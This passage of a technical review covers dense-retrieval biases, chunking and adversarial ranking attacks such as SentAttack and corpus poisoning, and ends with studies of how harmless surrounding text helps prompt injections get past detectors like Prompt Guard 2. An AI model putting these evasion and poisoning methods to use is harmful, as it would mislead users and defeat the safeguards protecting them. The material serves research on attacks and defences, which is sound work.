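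*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) tests the effect on natural documents, without any padding. It takes 92,749 questions from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset built on short passages averaging 117 words, and groups them by where in the passage the answer begins. These are some of the nDCG@10 scores:

| System | Answer in the first 100 characters | Answer after 500 characters |
|---|---|---|
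| BM25 (counts shared words) | 76.6% | 79.5% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 85.2% | 71.1% |
| GTE Qwen2 7B | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Voyage voyage-3-large | 89.9% | 86.7% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 93.5% | 94.5% |

BM25 is an older search method that scores documents by the words they share with the query, wherever those words occur. Its scores did not fall when the answer came late in the passage, so those questions are not simply harder. The bias is common among encoders but avoidable. OpenAI's encoder lost 14 points, while NV-Embed-v2 lost only about two.

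The last system in the table is a reranker, a model that processes the query and a document together and outputs a score. Rerankers showed no bias towards the start of a document. They are too slow to run on a whole collection, so search engines use them to reorder a shortlist from a faster method. A reranker can correct the order of that shortlist, but it can't recover a document that is missing from it because of padding.

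#### Where the preference comes from

Some of the bias arises in the attention layers. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, in every possible order, and compared the document's embedding with that of each article alone. The document's embedding was closest to that of whichever article came first, and usually furthest from those of the second and third.

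One of their two encoders, mGTE, uses the first token's vector as the embedding. In its last six layers, that token attended more to the first 128 tokens of content than to any later block of the same size. When the researchers equalized its attention across the blocks, the embedding represented later articles better, without any retraining.

Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *LMK > CLS*, give a reason for this pattern. Under rotary encoding, a common method of tracking word order, attention between two tokens tends to weaken with distance, so the first token of a long text tends to attend less to tokens near the end. Training on short texts makes this imbalance worse.

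The other encoder Schuhmacher and colleagues tested, Jina v3, gives every token equal weight in its average. The average still represented the first article best, because attention had already changed the token vectors. An article's token vectors stayed close to their usual values when it came first in the document and changed more when it came later.

#### An encoder that favours the end

GTE Qwen2 1.5B behaves differently. At 500 tokens with off-topic padding, it scored 11.3% when the passage came first and 25.9% when it came last. At 4,000 tokens, the scores were 6.2% and 33.2%. The encoder found a passage at the end more often when it made up 2% of the document than when it made up 14%, which is impossible under any formula that weights all tokens equally.

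Dinzinger and colleagues link this to the encoder's use of relative positions to track word order. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, since the rotary encoders Lee and colleagues tested also use relative positions but were strongly biased toward the start of the text. Pooling is a more likely cause. GTE Qwen2 is built from a text-generating language model, and such encoders usually take the last token's vector as the embedding. According to *Causal2Vec* (2025), that vector depends heavily on the tokens near the end of the text.

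The preference can also change with length, as it did for the larger GTE Qwen2. With off-topic padding, it did better with the passage at the start at 500 tokens (37.4% against 23.0%) and at the end at 4,000 tokens (33.9% against 17.8%). This change also reconciles the padding experiment with *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, where the same encoder favoured the start but no passage was longer than about a thousand words.

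Unrelated text is most effective against Arctic M when it comes before the passage, but more effective against GTE Qwen2 1.5B when it comes after. Someone who wanted to make a passage harder to find would therefore need to know which encoder the search uses.

### Is it the length or the content?

Padding a document makes it longer and its content more mixed, and either change could lower its rank. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRep*, separated the two effects. Their search engine helps AI agents find "skills", documents that describe how to do a type of task. They added eight sections to the right document for each of 5,400 requests. In one version, the sections came from other skills, and in another, they were generic, template-like sections. In the last, they were copies of the document's own least relevant section, which added length but no new content.

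The scores below are MRR@10, which gives a query 100 points if the highest-ranked relevant document is first, 50 if it is second, 33 if it is third, and so on, with 0 if it is below tenth.

| Padding | One vector per document | One vector per section | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Sections from other skills | −9.7 | +0.3 | −6.2 |
| Generic sections | −5.2 | +0.4 | −6.3 |
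| Copies of its own section | −1.4 | 0.0 | −5.7 |

For the encoder with one vector per document, the content of the padding mattered far more than its length. Adding eight sections of unrelated text reduced retrieval performance seven times as much as adding eight copies of the document's own text. BM25's performance fell by about the same amount in both cases, because it penalizes long documents regardless of what the added text says.

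These losses are much smaller than those in the MS MARCO experiment. This is probably because skill documents already have several sections, so the added sections make up a smaller share of the text than 428 added tokens do alongside 72 original ones.

Gao and colleagues reached a similar result by building longer texts out of single sentences. They repeated each sentence up to ten times, joined it to the sentences that followed it, or joined it to random sentences from the same collection. They then searched with the original sentences and checked whether the nearest neighbour was still the same. It almost always stayed the same when they repeated sentences, but only about 70% of the time when they added following or random sentences, and less often as the texts grew.

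### Anisotropy, and how length changes a cosine

Text length can change similarity scores even when it does little to the order of search results. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, by Liu and Shu, isolates this effect with 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words. The researchers cut every comment to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words and calculated the average cosine similarity between different comments at each length, so the comments' authors and topics stayed the same throughout.

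Length alone made unrelated comments look more alike under two of the three encoders. Their average similarity rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150 under BGE, and from 0.904 to 0.968 under DeBERTa. Under mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no clear trend.

The cause is anisotropy, the crowding of vectors around one direction. We can think of each token's vector as a part that all texts share plus a part that depends on meaning. When the encoder averages many tokens, the shared parts add up, while the meaning-dependent parts point in different directions and partly cancel. The shared part therefore dominates more as the text gets longer. Liu and Shu found that longer comments lay closer to the average direction of the whole collection under both BGE and DeBERTa.

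A short calculation shows when to expect the effect. Take two texts, each made of k parts of equal weight, with every part's vector scaled to length 1. Let c be the average cosine between parts of different texts and w the average cosine between parts of the same text. Adding up the parts of each text gives two vectors whose dot product is k²c. The squared length of each is k + k(k − 1)w. The cosine between the two texts is therefore about

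kc / (1 + (k − 1)w)

If the encoder's embeddings have no shared direction, c is zero for unrelated texts and stays zero at any length. If a text only repeats itself, w is 1 and the cosine stays at c at any length. In all other cases, the cosine rises from c towards c/w as the texts get longer. It rises most when the parts of a text are as unrelated to each other as they are to other texts, which is what off-topic padding produces.

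Jina AI's measurements of its own encoder, Jina v3, can be compared with this formula. Different documents from a library-science collection had an average cosine of 0.343. When the company joined the documents in groups of ten, the average between groups was 0.658. With k = 10 and both c and w at 0.343, the formula gives 0.84. It correctly predicts that joining documents raises the average cosine but overestimates the increase, perhaps because neighbouring documents in the collection are more alike than random ones.

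Real encoders also react a little to pure repetition, which should have no effect under the formula. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) describes a "length attack" in which encoders rated a pair of texts as more similar after one of them had been copied several times. Jina AI's article, by contrast, asserts that joining copies of one document would not change its scores. Gao and colleagues found that repeating sentences ten times drew their embeddings slightly closer together. On scientific abstracts, the change was about a third of the change from adding random sentences.

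These effects matter most where a system uses a fixed similarity threshold. Jina AI notes that a cosine of 0.5 would be a plausible cut-off for its single documents but would accept nearly all pairs of joined documents, related or not. Ranking is safer, because a shift that affects all documents equally leaves their order unchanged. That may be why encoders with very different degrees of anisotropy can be about equally good at search. Gao and colleagues conclude that crowding among vectors is harmful mainly when it comes from mixing topics within one text.

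### Why subtracting the average can mislead

Since the problem comes from a shared direction, an obvious remedy is centring, which means subtracting the collection's average embedding from every text's embedding. Software usually then rescales each result to length 1.

Centring did not remove the effect of length in the Reddit data. Under DeBERTa, the average cosine between centred comments was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each have their own region of the space, away from the overall average, so the comments within each group looked unusually similar.

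The rescaling can do worse damage. Suppose two very typical texts have the embeddings (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the collection's average is (1, 0). Their cosine is 0.98. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), which point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. These remaining vectors are short and may be little more than noise, but rescaling makes them as long as any other vector.

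Liu and Shu show this in data from an earlier experiment, in which people wrote short stories with or without an AI-supplied idea. The stories written with one AI idea were more alike, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations depending on the encoder. After centring and rescaling, they seemed less alike, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall average, so subtracting that average left them with the shortest vectors. Liu and Shu recommend comparing only texts of similar length, or measuring each text's squared distance from its group's average without rescaling. The second method correctly showed the AI-assisted stories to be more alike under all three encoders.

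Removing shared directions can still be useful in search, where the aim is a better ranking and any improvement can be measured. Sun and colleagues removed a few of the strongest shared directions from their document vectors and rescaled the vectors. This raised MRR@10 by 5.6 points for an encoder they had not trained for the task and by 1.6 points for one they had. Removing more directions would have made the ranking worse, because the next few also help to tell documents apart.

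### Splitting documents into chunks

The usual defence against padding is to split each document into chunks and embed each chunk separately, instead of representing the whole document by one vector. The search engine then scores the document by its highest-scoring chunk. Unrelated text in other chunks does not affect the score of the chunk that contains the answer.

Dinzinger and colleagues tested this with Jina v3 on a sample of their off-topic documents, which averaged about 2,100 tokens. The score was 22.9% when each document was encoded whole. Splitting the documents into fixed-length chunks raised it to 44.5%. When the researchers used the known start and end of each passage to isolate it exactly, the score was 78.6%, about as high as for unpadded passages.

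A real search engine has no access to those boundaries. A 256-token chunk that contains all of a 72-token passage is 72% other text, so in the invented example above it would score 0.29, compared with 0.70 for the passage alone. Some chunk boundaries will also cut the passage in two.

Two more sophisticated ways of splitting did no better. One, semantic chunking, starts a new chunk wherever neighbouring sentences are unusually dissimilar. It scored only 34.4%, although it should suit documents made of unrelated pieces. The best setting the researchers found used the median similarity as its threshold. This puts a break at about half of all sentence boundaries, so it probably cut up many of the passages too.

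Late chunking runs the whole document through the encoder before averaging each chunk's token vectors separately. This is intended to make each chunk's vector reflect some of the surrounding text. It scored 41.6%, slightly less than fixed chunks. When the surrounding text is junk, attention can carry some of its influence into the passage's token vectors before the split.

#### What it costs on short documents

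Splitting a short, coherent document separates sentences that belong together. The table gives nDCG@10 for Jina v3 on six ordinary collections and on the padded sample:

| Collection | Average tokens | Whole document | Fixed chunks | Late chunking | Semantic chunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (finance) | 176 | 47.3% | 46.2% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 317 | 72.3% | 71.8% | 73.2% | 71.1% |
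| TREC-COVID | 318 | 77.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 70.9% |
| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 337 | 36.7% | 35.5% | 36.8% | 35.2% |
| MS MARCO documents | 1,605 | 70.2% | 73.0% | 71.6% | Not tested |
| NarrativeQA (books and scripts) | 74,844 | 34.3% | 74.0% | 40.6% | Not tested |
| Off-topic padded sample | 2,106 | 22.9% | 44.5% | 41.6% | 34.4% |

On the four collections of short documents, fixed chunks lowered scores by 0.5 to 4.7 points, while late chunking barely lowered them. Fixed chunks did best on the longer documents. The large gain on NarrativeQA is not all due to less dilution. Jina v3 accepts at most 8,192 tokens, so it could not process most of a typical NarrativeQA text without splitting it.

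More elaborate splitting rarely improves search enough to justify the extra processing time. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on six search collections with four encoders. Splitting at paragraph breaks gave the best average for three of the encoders, and fixed chunks did best for the fourth. LumberChunker, which uses a language model to find where the topic changes, did no better on average and processed about one document per second, compared with more than 1,800 for paragraph breaks. However, it was the best method for finding a passage within a single book. Late chunking reduced average performance on that task by between 4% and 53%, depending on the encoder. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it makes chunks from the same book too similar.

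Chunks can also be too small. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in a Single Vector*, encoded chunks separately, then averaged the resulting vectors into one per document, so the search engine stored no more vectors than before. For Dream, the best of their four encoders, chunks of 1,024 tokens raised the average score on a set of long-document tests from 63.4 without splitting to 81.9, but chunks of 128 tokens lowered it to 61.2.

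In one of the tests, which hides a short fact in more than 4,000 tokens of other text, Dream ranked the right document first 74% of the time when the chunks were encoded separately, up from 23%. The average of the chunks still contains all the irrelevant text at full weight, so separate encoding would hardly have helped if the averaging described by the padding formula were the whole problem. Much of the loss in very long documents must therefore happen inside the encoder, before the final average.

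Some systems put a label in front of each chunk, such as the titles of the sections it came from, to try to restore lost context. This adds a small amount of padding, and its effect again depends on the content. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), true section titles improved results on both collections tested. Shuffled titles of the same length and format made no difference on Wikipedia articles and slightly worsened results on scientific papers.

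Whether to split documents into sections depends on how much padding the collection contains. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, clean documents scored 2.8 points higher with one vector each than with one vector per section. Adding two sections from other skills lowered the single-vector score by 7.0 points and left the per-section score unchanged, so the per-section vectors then scored higher.

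## Raising a document's search rank by adding text and swapping words

Padding made the MS MARCO passages harder to find because the added text was not chosen to match the query. A site owner who wants more visitors can add text and swap words to move the page's embedding towards that of a popular query.

An edit must move the page's embedding in the right direction and far enough to overtake pages that are already close to the query. Suppose a page scores 0.20 against a query and the tenth result scores 0.75. By the angle argument in the first section, an edit must turn the page's embedding by at least 37 degrees to reach the top ten, so the new version's similarity to the old one would be at most 0.80.

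Adding text can cover most of this distance. If the attacker appends a text of the same length that scores 0.80 against the query and has a similarity of 0.1 to the page, the padding formula gives the longer page a score of 0.67. The remaining gap is about 6 degrees, which a few well-chosen swaps might close. SentAttack, a 2026 attack, combines added text and word swaps in this way, while most earlier attacks only swapped words.

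### Early attacks on ranking models

Researchers first studied how to lower the rank of relevant documents. In *One word at a time*, Raval and Verma (2020) replaced between one and five words in relevant documents with similar words, using only the ranking model's scores as a guide. They tested three older models that compare fixed word embeddings of the query and the document. Changing one word lowered every relevant document by at least one place. On MS MARCO, it lowered more than 85% of them by at least five places with two of the models, but only 11% with the third. The altered texts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the originals.

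*One Word is Enough* (2026) describes a single-word attack that uses a word chosen to suit the query. It succeeds about half the time, and the altered text stays more than 97% similar to the original. Documents in the middle of the ranking were the most vulnerable. The attack uses the ranking model's gradients, so it requires access to the model's internals.

*PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for attacks that raise a document's rank when the attacker can see only the ranked lists. It targets a reranker built on BERT and trains a surrogate model on the reranker's lists, treating the top result for each query as relevant and the others as irrelevant. The surrogate's gradients indicate which words most affect a document's rank and how their vectors should change. For each of up to 50 words, or 20 in a short passage, PRADA picks a synonym that fits the desired change, using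 the same kind of counter-fitted word embeddings as TextFooler. It then checks the document's new rank in the real search system and keeps the swap only if the rank has improved.

PRADA swapped words in documents that ranked between 11th and 100th. It raised the rank of 96.7% of long web documents by changing 4.0% of their words, and of 91.4% of short passages by changing 7.8%. In one example, a page about Japan's government rose from 60th to 35th place. The swaps left some odd sentences, such as one in which the constitution became "he".

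Any rise in rank counted as a success, which made the test easy to pass. Even replacing the first 50 words of a long document with random words raised its rank 65.9% of the time. PRADA still succeeded on 94.7% of long documents when Wu and colleagues replaced the surrogate's directions with random ones. Success fell to 39.6% when the program instead replaced all the important words at once with the words nearest to the altered vectors. Much of PRADA's success therefore seems to come from trying each swap on the real system.

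### Getting past the first stage

Attacking a reranker can't raise a page that the retrieval stage never shortlists. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed the first attack on the retrieval stage itself. They targeted coCondenser, a BERT-based encoder, in a system that then reranked the results with PROP.

They first checked whether PRADA's altered documents would survive retrieval. Of the long documents, 55.7% fell in the encoder's ranking, and 38.6% dropped out of the shortlist of 100. Swaps that raised a document's rank with a reranker often lowered it at this earlier stage. A reranker processes the query and the document together, so a swap can help by changing how one word in the document relates to one word in the query. Because an encoder processes the document without the query, a swap helps there only if it moves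 the whole document's embedding closer to the query's.

Their own attack, MCARA (multi-view contrastive adversarial retrieval attack), trains a surrogate encoder on the search system's ranked lists. It embeds the top results for the target query, groups them into a few clusters, and derives a version of the target document's embedding for each cluster. It then chooses word swaps that should move each version closer to the centre of its cluster and further from the document's current neighbours.

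On a mix of long documents ranked outside the top 100, MCARA moved 31.2% into the top ten and 69.9% into the top 100. Keyword stuffing, which overwrites part of a document with words from the query, moved 27.1% and 61.1%. A version of PRADA adapted to attack the encoder moved only 50.9% into the top 100. MCARA did only modestly better than stuffing, but its documents looked far more natural. Annotators judged 82% of them unaltered, compared with 85% of real documents and 6% of stuffed ones.

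### How SentAttack combines added text with swaps

*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) targets the same encoder and reranker, but its attacker can add whole sentences. The attacker sees only the top ten results for each query, which is little material for training a surrogate, so it submits each result as a new query and collects those results too. It treats the original top ten as good matches for the query, the documents found through them as near misses, and results for unrelated queries as clear mismatches. The surrogate, another BERT-based encoder, learns to place a query closer to its good matches than to the other two groups.

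SentAttack worked nearly as well with the surrogate as with full access to the real encoder. On a mix of long documents, it put 35.2% into the top ten using the surrogate and 38.8% using the real encoder. Leaving the near misses out of the surrogate's training lowered its figure to 32.1%.

The program next gathers several hundred documents related to the target query and embeds them with the surrogate. It selects five that have many close neighbours but are far from any denser group, each meant to represent a different aspect of the topic. It then appends each one separately to the target document, making five candidates. Under the averaging picture, a candidate scores higher than the original document if the added document is closer to the query than the original was.

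Finally, the program swaps words throughout the combined text to raise its similarity to the query (weighted 0.6) and keep its embedding close to that of the added document (weighted 0.4). It uses the surrogate's gradients to find the most influential words, and each replacement must meet a minimum similarity to the word it replaces. The program explores three promising sequences of swaps at a time, because the best first swap may not be part of the best combination.

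#### Which part does the work

Wei and colleagues also tested each technique alone. The table shows how many long MS MARCO documents each method moved into the encoder's top ten, before any reranking:

| Original rank | Keyword stuffing | MCARA | Added text only | Swaps only | SentAttack (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 200 | 37.8% | 43.5% | 27.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% |
| 201 to 1,000 | 27.2% | 28.1% | 15.8% | 32.8% | 51.9% |
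| Below 1,000 | 15.1% | 24.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 34.9% |

Swapping words alone worked better than adding text alone at every starting rank. For the lowest-ranked documents, combining the two worked 34.9% of the time, more than the sum of their separate success rates (20.1%). Short passages showed the same pattern. Among those that started below 10,000th place, added text brought 2.2% into the top 100, swaps brought 12.1%, and the two together brought 31.2%.

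We would expect this from the decision margin. A distant document may need to move further than either technique can move it alone, while a document near the top ten may get there with either one. But the added text also gives the program more words to swap, which could explain part of the gain. Swapping words only in the original document, after adding the text, would have separated the two explanations.

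The size of SentAttack's lead is uncertain. Wei and colleagues also tested it on a random third of the same documents, where its success rate should have been close to 47.4%, the average of the last column. They report 36.1% and don't explain the difference. MCARA's success rate on that set was 32.0%, so SentAttack led by only about four points. Most of their results for older attacks also match those in Liu and colleagues' paper to the decimal, although that paper used a different number of randomly chosen queries. The ablation is more trustworthy than the comparison with other attacks because Wei and colleagues must have run every version of SentAttack in it themselves.

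Both papers also report the average rank gain as a percentage of the original rank, counting failures as zero. A document that moves from 1,000th to 50th place gains 95%. SentAttack's averages on long documents were 85.6%, 82.3% and 55.7% for the three starting ranges, with success defined as reaching the top 100. These averages add little to the success rates, because any document that enters the top 100 from below 1,000th place gains at least 90%. Some of the averages for older attacks are higher than the corresponding success rates, which is impossible when failures count as zero.

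#### Three pages promoted for the wrong query

The paper's worked examples are harder to reconcile with the averaging picture. All three concern passages promoted for the query "hillsborough community college president":

| Original passage | Original rank | After the best addition | After swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of the acronym GRIP | 1,025 | 2 | 18 |
| The meaning of "plaza" in Hindi | 8,067 | 243 | 1 |
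| Why midnight is 12 am | Below 10,000 | 243 | 1 |

A dictionary entry for the verb "linger", which has nothing to do with colleges, worked best in all three cases. The search for related documents uses each result as the next query, so it may have drifted off the subject. Adding a second entry for "linger" lowered the GRIP passage to 6,662nd place, so the subject of the added text can't explain the effect. The encoder may have responded to some accidental feature of the first entry.

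Swaps chosen with a surrogate can lower a passage's real rank. The GRIP passage ranked second after text was added, but the swaps pushed it down to 18th. The program chooses swaps by the surrogate's scores and, unlike PRADA, does not check them against the real ranking.

Many of the replacements aren't synonyms. In the passage about "plaza", the word "Hindi" became "Minneapolis", "Asian", "Maha" and "Kumar" in different places. The passage ranked first, but it no longer explained what "plaza" means in Hindi.

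#### The theory behind the addition

Wei and colleagues give a mathematical argument for adding text, using the averaging picture. Let α be the added text's share of the combined length, t the original document's score against the query and u the added text's score. They show that the combined text's score under the real encoder should rise by at least

α(u − t) − η − 2δ

where η is the error from treating the combined embedding as an average, and δ is the largest distance between the surrogate's embedding of any text and the real encoder's. In the invented example at the start of this section, α(u − t) is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, so the score would rise as long as the errors were smaller than that.

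The last term should be 4δ, because each score can differ between the two encoders by up to 2δ and a gain is the difference between two scores. A more serious problem is that the surrogate's vectors can be far from the real encoder's even when both produce identical rankings, as they would if one encoder's vectors were a rotated copy of the other's. In that case δ could be very large, and the formula would guarantee nothing. The paper does not measure η or δ, so its argument gives a reason to expect a relevant addition to help but doesn't prove that it will.

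The argument also assumes that the encoder processes all the added text. The long documents average 1,129 words, while BERT-based encoders usually accept at most 512 tokens. Text at the end of a typical document might therefore have no effect unless the researchers shortened the document first. The short passages, which average 58 words, avoid this problem.

### What the synonym limit costs the attacker

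Stricter rules about synonyms make SentAttack much less effective. On a mix of short passages, raising the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share reaching the top 1,000 from 64.7% to 38.4%. Morris and colleagues' stricter filters weakened TextFooler even more.

An attacker who doesn't care about meaning can insert any tokens. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran such an attack, which starts with a random 50-token passage and a group of training queries. It replaces one token at a time with any token in the encoder's vocabulary, using gradients to find replacements that bring the passage closer to the queries.

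The result can be far more powerful than a synonym attack. With the Contriever encoder, a single passage placed among 2.7 million others appeared in the top 20 results for 80.1% of test questions, none of which the attacker had seen. With fifty passages, at least one appeared in the top 20 for 99.2% of the questions. SentAttack, by contrast, tailors each document to one known query. Results varied greatly between encoders. With DPR, which was trained on questions from the same dataset, a single passage did not reach the top 20 for any test question, and at least one of fifty passages reached it for 7.0%.

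Contriever's scoring method explains part of its weakness. It ranks passages by dot product without scaling embeddings to length 1, so a passage can rank higher by having a longer vector as well as by pointing in a direction closer to the query's. In another test on Contriever, the attack passages had an average vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. Ranking by cosine similarity would remove this advantage.

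The attack passages are nonsense, with phrases such as "bladed groin candle leonardo". A filter can detect such text by its high perplexity, which means that a language model predicts the words poorly. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) compares this attack with a new one that changes the embedding directly and then converts it back into more natural text. On one set of MS MARCO queries, the older attack's texts had a perplexity of 6,033 and reached the top ten 68.2% of the time, compared with 189 and 43.4% for the new attack. The attack with more natural text was again less successful, although neither attack tried to preserve meaning.

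Texts made of arbitrary tokens also tend to fail on encoders other than the one used to create them. When Li and colleagues tested their passages on an encoder they had not attacked, the success rate was usually zero. SentAttack lost only a few points when it used a surrogate in place of the target, but that surrogate was trained on the target's rankings, so the comparison doesn't prove that synonym swaps transfer better.

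Keyword stuffing also does not preserve a passage's meaning, but it takes less effort. Against PRADA's reranker, it raised the rank of 99.5% of short passages, a larger share than PRADA did. It works only if the attacker knows which words to repeat. *GASLITEing the Retrieval (2024)* tested attacks on a broad range of unknown queries, and stuffed passages did not reach the top 100. The earlier arbitrary-token attack, using 100 passages, put a passage in the top ten for fewer than 6% of queries.

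### What would change in a working search system

PRADA's attacker needs the document's new rank after every attempted swap, up to 50 times for a long document. In an experiment, the new rank is available immediately. On the web, a search engine would first have to index each new version, and competing pages might change in the meantime. SentAttack avoids this by making its swaps on a surrogate, but building the surrogate takes many searches. Its results improved until it had collected about 500 related documents for each target query. At ten results per search, that takes at least 50 searches, many of them with a whole document as the query, which is an unusual pattern that a service could notice.

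Wei and colleagues also assume that the attacker can add documents to the collection and knows the query in advance. Both assumptions are plausible for a company promoting its own page for a popular search. They are less plausible when a collection accepts only approved documents or when users phrase their questions unpredictably. Researchers tested PRADA, MCARA and SentAttack on models they ran themselves, so the attacks' success against a live search service is unknown.

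#### The second stage removes most of the gains

A later reranking stage makes a large difference. Wei and colleagues passed the shortlists of 100 long documents, including SentAttack's successes, to the PROP reranker. They report the share of altered documents that ended up in its top ten. If we take this as a share of those that had reached the shortlist, we can estimate how many got through both stages:

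| Original rank | Top ten after retrieval | Top 100 after retrieval | Share of these in the reranker's top ten | Estimated success through both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 200 | 55.4% | 93.7% | 13.5% | 12.6% |
| 201 to 1,000 | 51.9% | 84.1% | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| Below 1,000 | 34.9% | 57.5% | 4.9% | 2.8% |

For documents that started below 1,000th place, reranking cut the success rate from about one in three to about one in 35. This makes sense, because an altered page about midnight still doesn't name the college president a query asks for. MCARA did worse at this stage, and none of its lowest-ranked documents reached the reranker's top ten. Researchers have also built rerankers to withstand word swaps. *RobustMask* (2025), for example, presents a certified defence.

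Some systems don't rerank the retriever's results. Many chatbots that search for documents before answering retrieve only five or ten and pass them to a language model. If no reranker picks these from a longer list, an altered document only has to rank in the retriever's top five or ten to reach the model.

#### Spam filters and human readers

Synonym swaps get past older spam filters much more easily than keyword stuffing does. Wu and colleagues tested a detector for pages overloaded with search terms. At the most lenient setting they tried, it flagged 81.0% of stuffed documents and 7.1% of PRADA's. At the strictest, it flagged 99.4% of stuffed documents and 19.2% of PRADA's. Liu and colleagues tried even stricter settings of the same detector, and the strictest caught 44.1% of MCARA's documents. Neither paper reports how many ordinary pages the detector would flag at these settings, so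 the strictest ones may flag too many to be practical.

The evidence that SentAttack's texts look natural is weaker. The language model GPT-4o-mini gave them a fluency score of 3.77 out of 5. The score reported for MCARA was 3.81, identical to the one human annotators gave it in 2023. Wei and colleagues also used a model that judges whether one passage could follow another, which gave SentAttack's mixed set 0.81 and natural text 0.82. That similarity is weak evidence about whether a person would notice an abrupt change of topic, such as from an explanation of midnight to a dictionary entry for "linger".

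## Harmless text placed around an injected instruction

Many AI assistants process emails, web pages and other documents that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection, someone puts an instruction in such a document so that the assistant will follow it instead of its user's request.

One defence is to run the document through a detector first. This is a text classifier that outputs a score, which many systems treat as the probability of an attack, and the system blocks any document that scores above a threshold. The instruction may be a single sentence among many pages of harmless text, so the detector has much the same difficulty as a search engine looking for an answer in a padded document. Several recent experiments measured how surrounding text changes detectors' scores and decisions, but none measured how far an embedding moved.

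### The same instruction in a document and in filler

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three publicly released detectors: ProtectAI-v2, from the company Protect AI, and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Some of the test instructions had harmful wording, such as a scam. Others sounded innocent but still took over the assistant's task, for example by making it reply in another language. Biswas scored the instructions alone and then inside a fixed set of harmless documents. These are the average scores:

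| Detector | Innocent wording, alone | Innocent wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

ProtectAI-v2's average score for the innocent-sounding instructions fell from 0.523 to 0.070 when they were placed inside a document. The document also made the text longer, and length alone might have lowered the score. Biswas therefore surrounded the same instructions with either a coherent harmless document or neutral, meaningless padding of the same length. With no text added, the scores were equal. At 600 characters, the average score was 0.007 in the coherent document and 0.600 in the padding.

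One score fell almost to zero and the other rose. Added length would have lowered both, so the detector must have responded to the content of the added text.

Surrounding text can change the label when a linear classifier works on the average of the token vectors. The classifier's score for a whole text is then the average of the scores for its parts, weighted by length. Suppose a positive score means "injection". If a 20-token instruction would score +2 on its own and 60 tokens of surrounding text would score −1, the combined score is (20 × 2 − 60 × 1) / 80, or −0.25, and the label changes to "safe". If the surrounding text would score +1, the combined score is +1.25 and the label stays the same. ProtectAI-v2 is more complicated because attention lets the surrounding text change how the model represents the instruction itself.

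Biswas attributes the effect to the coherence of the surrounding text, but the test doesn't quite establish this, because a real document and meaningless padding also differ in vocabulary and subject. Shuffling the words of the same documents would have separated coherence from vocabulary. Biswas calls this part of the study exploratory, and 600 characters is only about 100 words.

Prompt Guard 2, by contrast, failed even without surrounding text, giving the innocent-sounding instructions a score near zero. Adding text could hardly lower that score, which stayed near zero throughout the length test. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 responded somewhat to harmful wording, with an average score of 0.105 against 0.001 for innocent wording. ProtectAI-v2 scored the innocent-sounding instructions higher than the harmful-sounding ones.

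### From scores to missed attacks

An average score doesn't show how many decisions changed. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector would flag about 1% of ordinary standalone prompts, which produced very low thresholds of 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2 and 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2. ProtectAI-v2's average of 0.070 inside a document is therefore still above its threshold, and the larger Prompt Guard 2's rise from 0.001 to 0.005 is enough to cross its threshold.

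The study's main test ran the detectors on 150 innocent-sounding instructions, each placed at the end of an email or a table. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 each missed 69.3% of them, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 96.7%. ProtectAI-v2 also flagged 39.7% of the clean documents. When the thresholds were reset to flag only 1% of clean documents, ProtectAI-v2 missed 99.3% of the attacks and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 96.0%. A better threshold would not have solved the problem for these two detectors, because their scores for clean and attacked documents overlapped.

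The documents in this test were short, with a median of 19 tokens including the instruction, so the instructions that the detectors missed made up a good part of the text.

### Padding around an attack email

In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) tested padding on a different kind of detector. The detector counts words, pairs of words and short runs of characters, gives more weight to the rarer ones (TF-IDF), and passes the results to linear classifiers. It also applies rules for suspicious phrasing and checks whether an email requests an action the user did not ask for.

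Padding the attacks with random harmless emails did not reduce recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches. Padding them with the harmless emails that the detector considered least risky had only a modest effect. Recall fell when the researchers used the detector's learned weights to choose the padding, whether they put it before or after the attack. The paper does not report the size of these effects.

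Random emails contain words that push a linear classifier's total in both directions, so adding them may never move the total across the decision threshold. Someone who knows the weights can choose words that all push it the same way. The random padding may still have lowered some scores without taking them below the threshold, which recall would not show because it depends only on the final decisions. The rules probably helped too, because a rule that looks for a particular phrase still finds it in a longer email.

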